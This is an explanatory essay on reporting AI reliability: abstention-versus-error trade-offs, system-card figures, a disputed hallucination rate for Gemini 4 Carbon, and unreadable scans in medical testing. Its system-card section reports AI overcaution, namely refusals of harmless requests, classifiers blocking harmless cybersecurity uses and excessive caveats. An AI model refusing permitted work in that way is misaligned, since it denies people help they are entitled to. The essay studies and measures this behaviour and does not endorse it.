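The choice of penalty hardly matters here, because even a very small one puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. It gives 2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than o4-mini but 49 fewer wrong ones, so o4-mini is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1/24 of the benefit of a correct one. Penalizing abstentions as well would change the ranking only if the penalty were nearly as large as the one for errors. If a wrong answer loses one point, an unanswered question would have to lose 0.92 points before o4-mini came out ahead.

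Some of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it answered only 48% of them, its errors would have fallen from 75 to about 36 per 100 questions, but its correct answers would have fallen from 24 to 12. GPT-5-thinking-mini made 26 errors and gave 22 correct answers, so random abstention alone can't explain its result.

The newer model is a real improvement over o4-mini but still a poor source of facts like these. Always abstaining would outscore it on this test whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.85 points.

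The grading rule could also affect the error rates. OpenAI counts a response as an abstention when "no specific answer is given", which would include vague replies. But even if a tenth of GPT-5-thinking-mini's abstentions were really errors, its error rate would be 31%, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

OpenAI's table doesn't include forced-answer accuracy, but the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues does. When both models had to answer every question, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, by more than chance would explain, so lower accuracy doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini abstained more often.

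Their rerun also shows how much an abstention rate can vary. Without instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the questions and had an accuracy of 16%. OpenAI had published figures of 52% and 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. With the rerun's figures, the ranking would flip at a penalty of about 0.08, which is still very low.

Three of the paper's four authors work or worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. However, the questions and code are public, and the paper's main experiment on four leading models cost less than $2,800, so a sceptic could repeat the comparison.

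### What the newest system cards disclose

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience. It also includes a chart that divides Mythos 5.1's responses into correct, incorrect and abstained.

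Someone who saw only the 0.57 quoted elsewhere could still work out limits on the shares of correct and wrong answers. The correct share must exceed the wrong share by 57 percentage points, and the two can't add up to more than 100%, so the model got between 57% and 78.5% right and at most 21.5% wrong.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which deducts one point per wrong answer, was lower by less than the margin of error. The ranking therefore reverses at a penalty of about one point per wrong answer. A user who is harmed more by a wrong answer than helped by a correct one might do better with the older model.

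This score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard, where Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 in September. Anthropic used only the published questions, which can end up in training data, and graded responses into three categories, while Artificial Analysis uses four. Different settings may also have contributed to the gap.

For safety, the card reports how often each model avoided helping with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

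| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 on claude.ai | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 on claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 on claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% |

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) cut unsafe replies by nearly five percentage points and added about one refusal per 300 harmless requests. That looks like a very good trade, but readers need both figures to judge it.

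However, the refusal rates are so close to zero that the harmless requests must have been fairly easy, since Opus 5 refused far more of the harder harmless requests in Jordan's tests. Anthropic also ran these evaluations without the classifiers that screen requests in the finished product, and it acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. Users can therefore still meet needless refusals even where the model's own rate is 0%.

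Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why both rates should be reported together. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model it was compared with, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A developer could have advertised only the first result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, a kind of hedging that a refusal rate would not measure.

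OpenAI's tests of difficult requests may overstate Astra's advantage because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will tend to look better than its predecessors on questions chosen because the predecessors failed, even if it fails just as often on other questions. OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent ordinary use and that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable. A claim such as "half as many unsafe replies" should therefore compare two models from the same table.

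Outsiders may also find it hard to measure Astra's refusals. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a test from an ordinary account could miss many of the refusals a flagged researcher would get.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is mainly about severe risks, with long chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers how broadly Google's safeguards cover dangerous uses and how well they resist attack. To judge those results, a reader also needs a count of the harmless requests that the same safeguards block. Someone checking a claim about Argon's factual errors would do better to start with Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparable scores for many developers' models.

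### A claim about Gemini 4 Carbon

News coverage often reduces all of this to one error rate. On 3 November 2026, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" in its headline. Ten days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The figure comes from AA-Omniscience v1.1 and is the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That minimum is sensible because it excludes models such as MiniCPM5 that get a low rate by answering almost nothing.

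If 4.2% is Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, "of the time" is misleading. The rate is a share of the responses that weren't correct, which make up at most 55% of all responses, so the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly.

The figure also doesn't match the v1.1 leaderboard, which lists Carbon at its high reasoning setting with a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. The model listed at 4% is Gemini 4 Argon. Voss may have used a different setting of Carbon or a later update, or confused the two models. Before repeating the number, a careful reader would check the model's full name, its setting and the date.

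Suppose the 4.2% belongs to Argon, and that Argon only just reached the 45% minimum. The two models would compare as follows.

| | Carbon (High) | Argon, if 45% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 4.2% |
| Correct | 59% | 45% |
| Wrong | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Unanswered or partially correct | 37% | 53% |
| Wrong ÷ answered (approximate) | 7% | 5% |

Argon's hallucination rate is well under half of Carbon's, but Carbon gives about 14 more correct answers per 100 questions and only 2 more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as a correct one does good. If Argon's accuracy were 49%, that threshold would be about four. A pharmacist might choose Argon, but most people would be better off with Carbon.

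These figures don't show how many correct answers either model withheld. A fair comparison would also need their error rates when both answer the same share of questions. Voss described Carbon as unreleased, so most readers couldn't get this data by running the questions themselves.

### Inconclusive results in medicine

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same problem with unreadable scans. They usually summarize results in a two-by-two table, which counts positive and negative results among people with and without the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. An unreadable scan fits none of the table's four cells, and researchers have often left such patients out.

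A three-by-two table adds a row for them. In this invented example, 200 people have a scan for blocked arteries.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 81 | 8 |
| Negative | 9 | 72 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

If the researchers leave out the unreadable scans, sensitivity is 81/90 and specificity is 72/80, both 90%. Under the intention-to-diagnose rule, everyone who had the scan stays in the calculation and an unreadable result counts as a failure, so sensitivity falls to 81% and specificity to 72%.

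In a 2012 *BMJ* paper, Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey analysed published studies of heart CT scans with and without the unreadable scans. In the 26 studies with enough information for a three-by-two table, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% without those scans and 92.7% with them. Including them raised the share of people with the disease whom the scan failed to identify from under 2% to over 7%.

Leaving out unreadable scans is like reporting only selective accuracy. The intention-to-diagnose rule corresponds to plain accuracy and has the same weakness, because it counts an unreadable scan the same as a wrong diagnosis even though the patient can usually have another test. The full table is more useful than either summary because a hospital can decide for itself how much weight to give each outcome.

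Official guidance supports this kind of disclosure. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 statistical guidance advises against discarding equivocal results.

Some medical AI developers already report unreadable cases. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, and flags images that aren't good enough to assess. In their 2018 trial, Abràmoff and colleagues reported that it could assess 96.1% of participants, along with its sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%). A clinic could therefore expect about 4 patients in 100 to need new photographs or another examination. A buyer could use a language model's abstention rate to plan in the same way.

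### The smallest useful set of figures

A trustworthy report on a model's reliability needs at least the following.

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of correct, wrong and unanswered questions | Calculate every error rate and the score at any penalty |
| Number correct when the model must always answer | Estimate how many correct answers its caution withholds |
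| Harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, out of how many, with filters switched on | See whether a safety gain came from refusing more of everything |
| Test version, model settings, instructions and grading rule | Judge whether two results are comparable, and repeat the test |

A developer who also publishes stated probabilities should report the Brier score of those probabilities beside the accuracy. The first row requires no additional testing, since any grader that separates wrong answers from abstentions has already counted both. The second row requires running the same questions once more.
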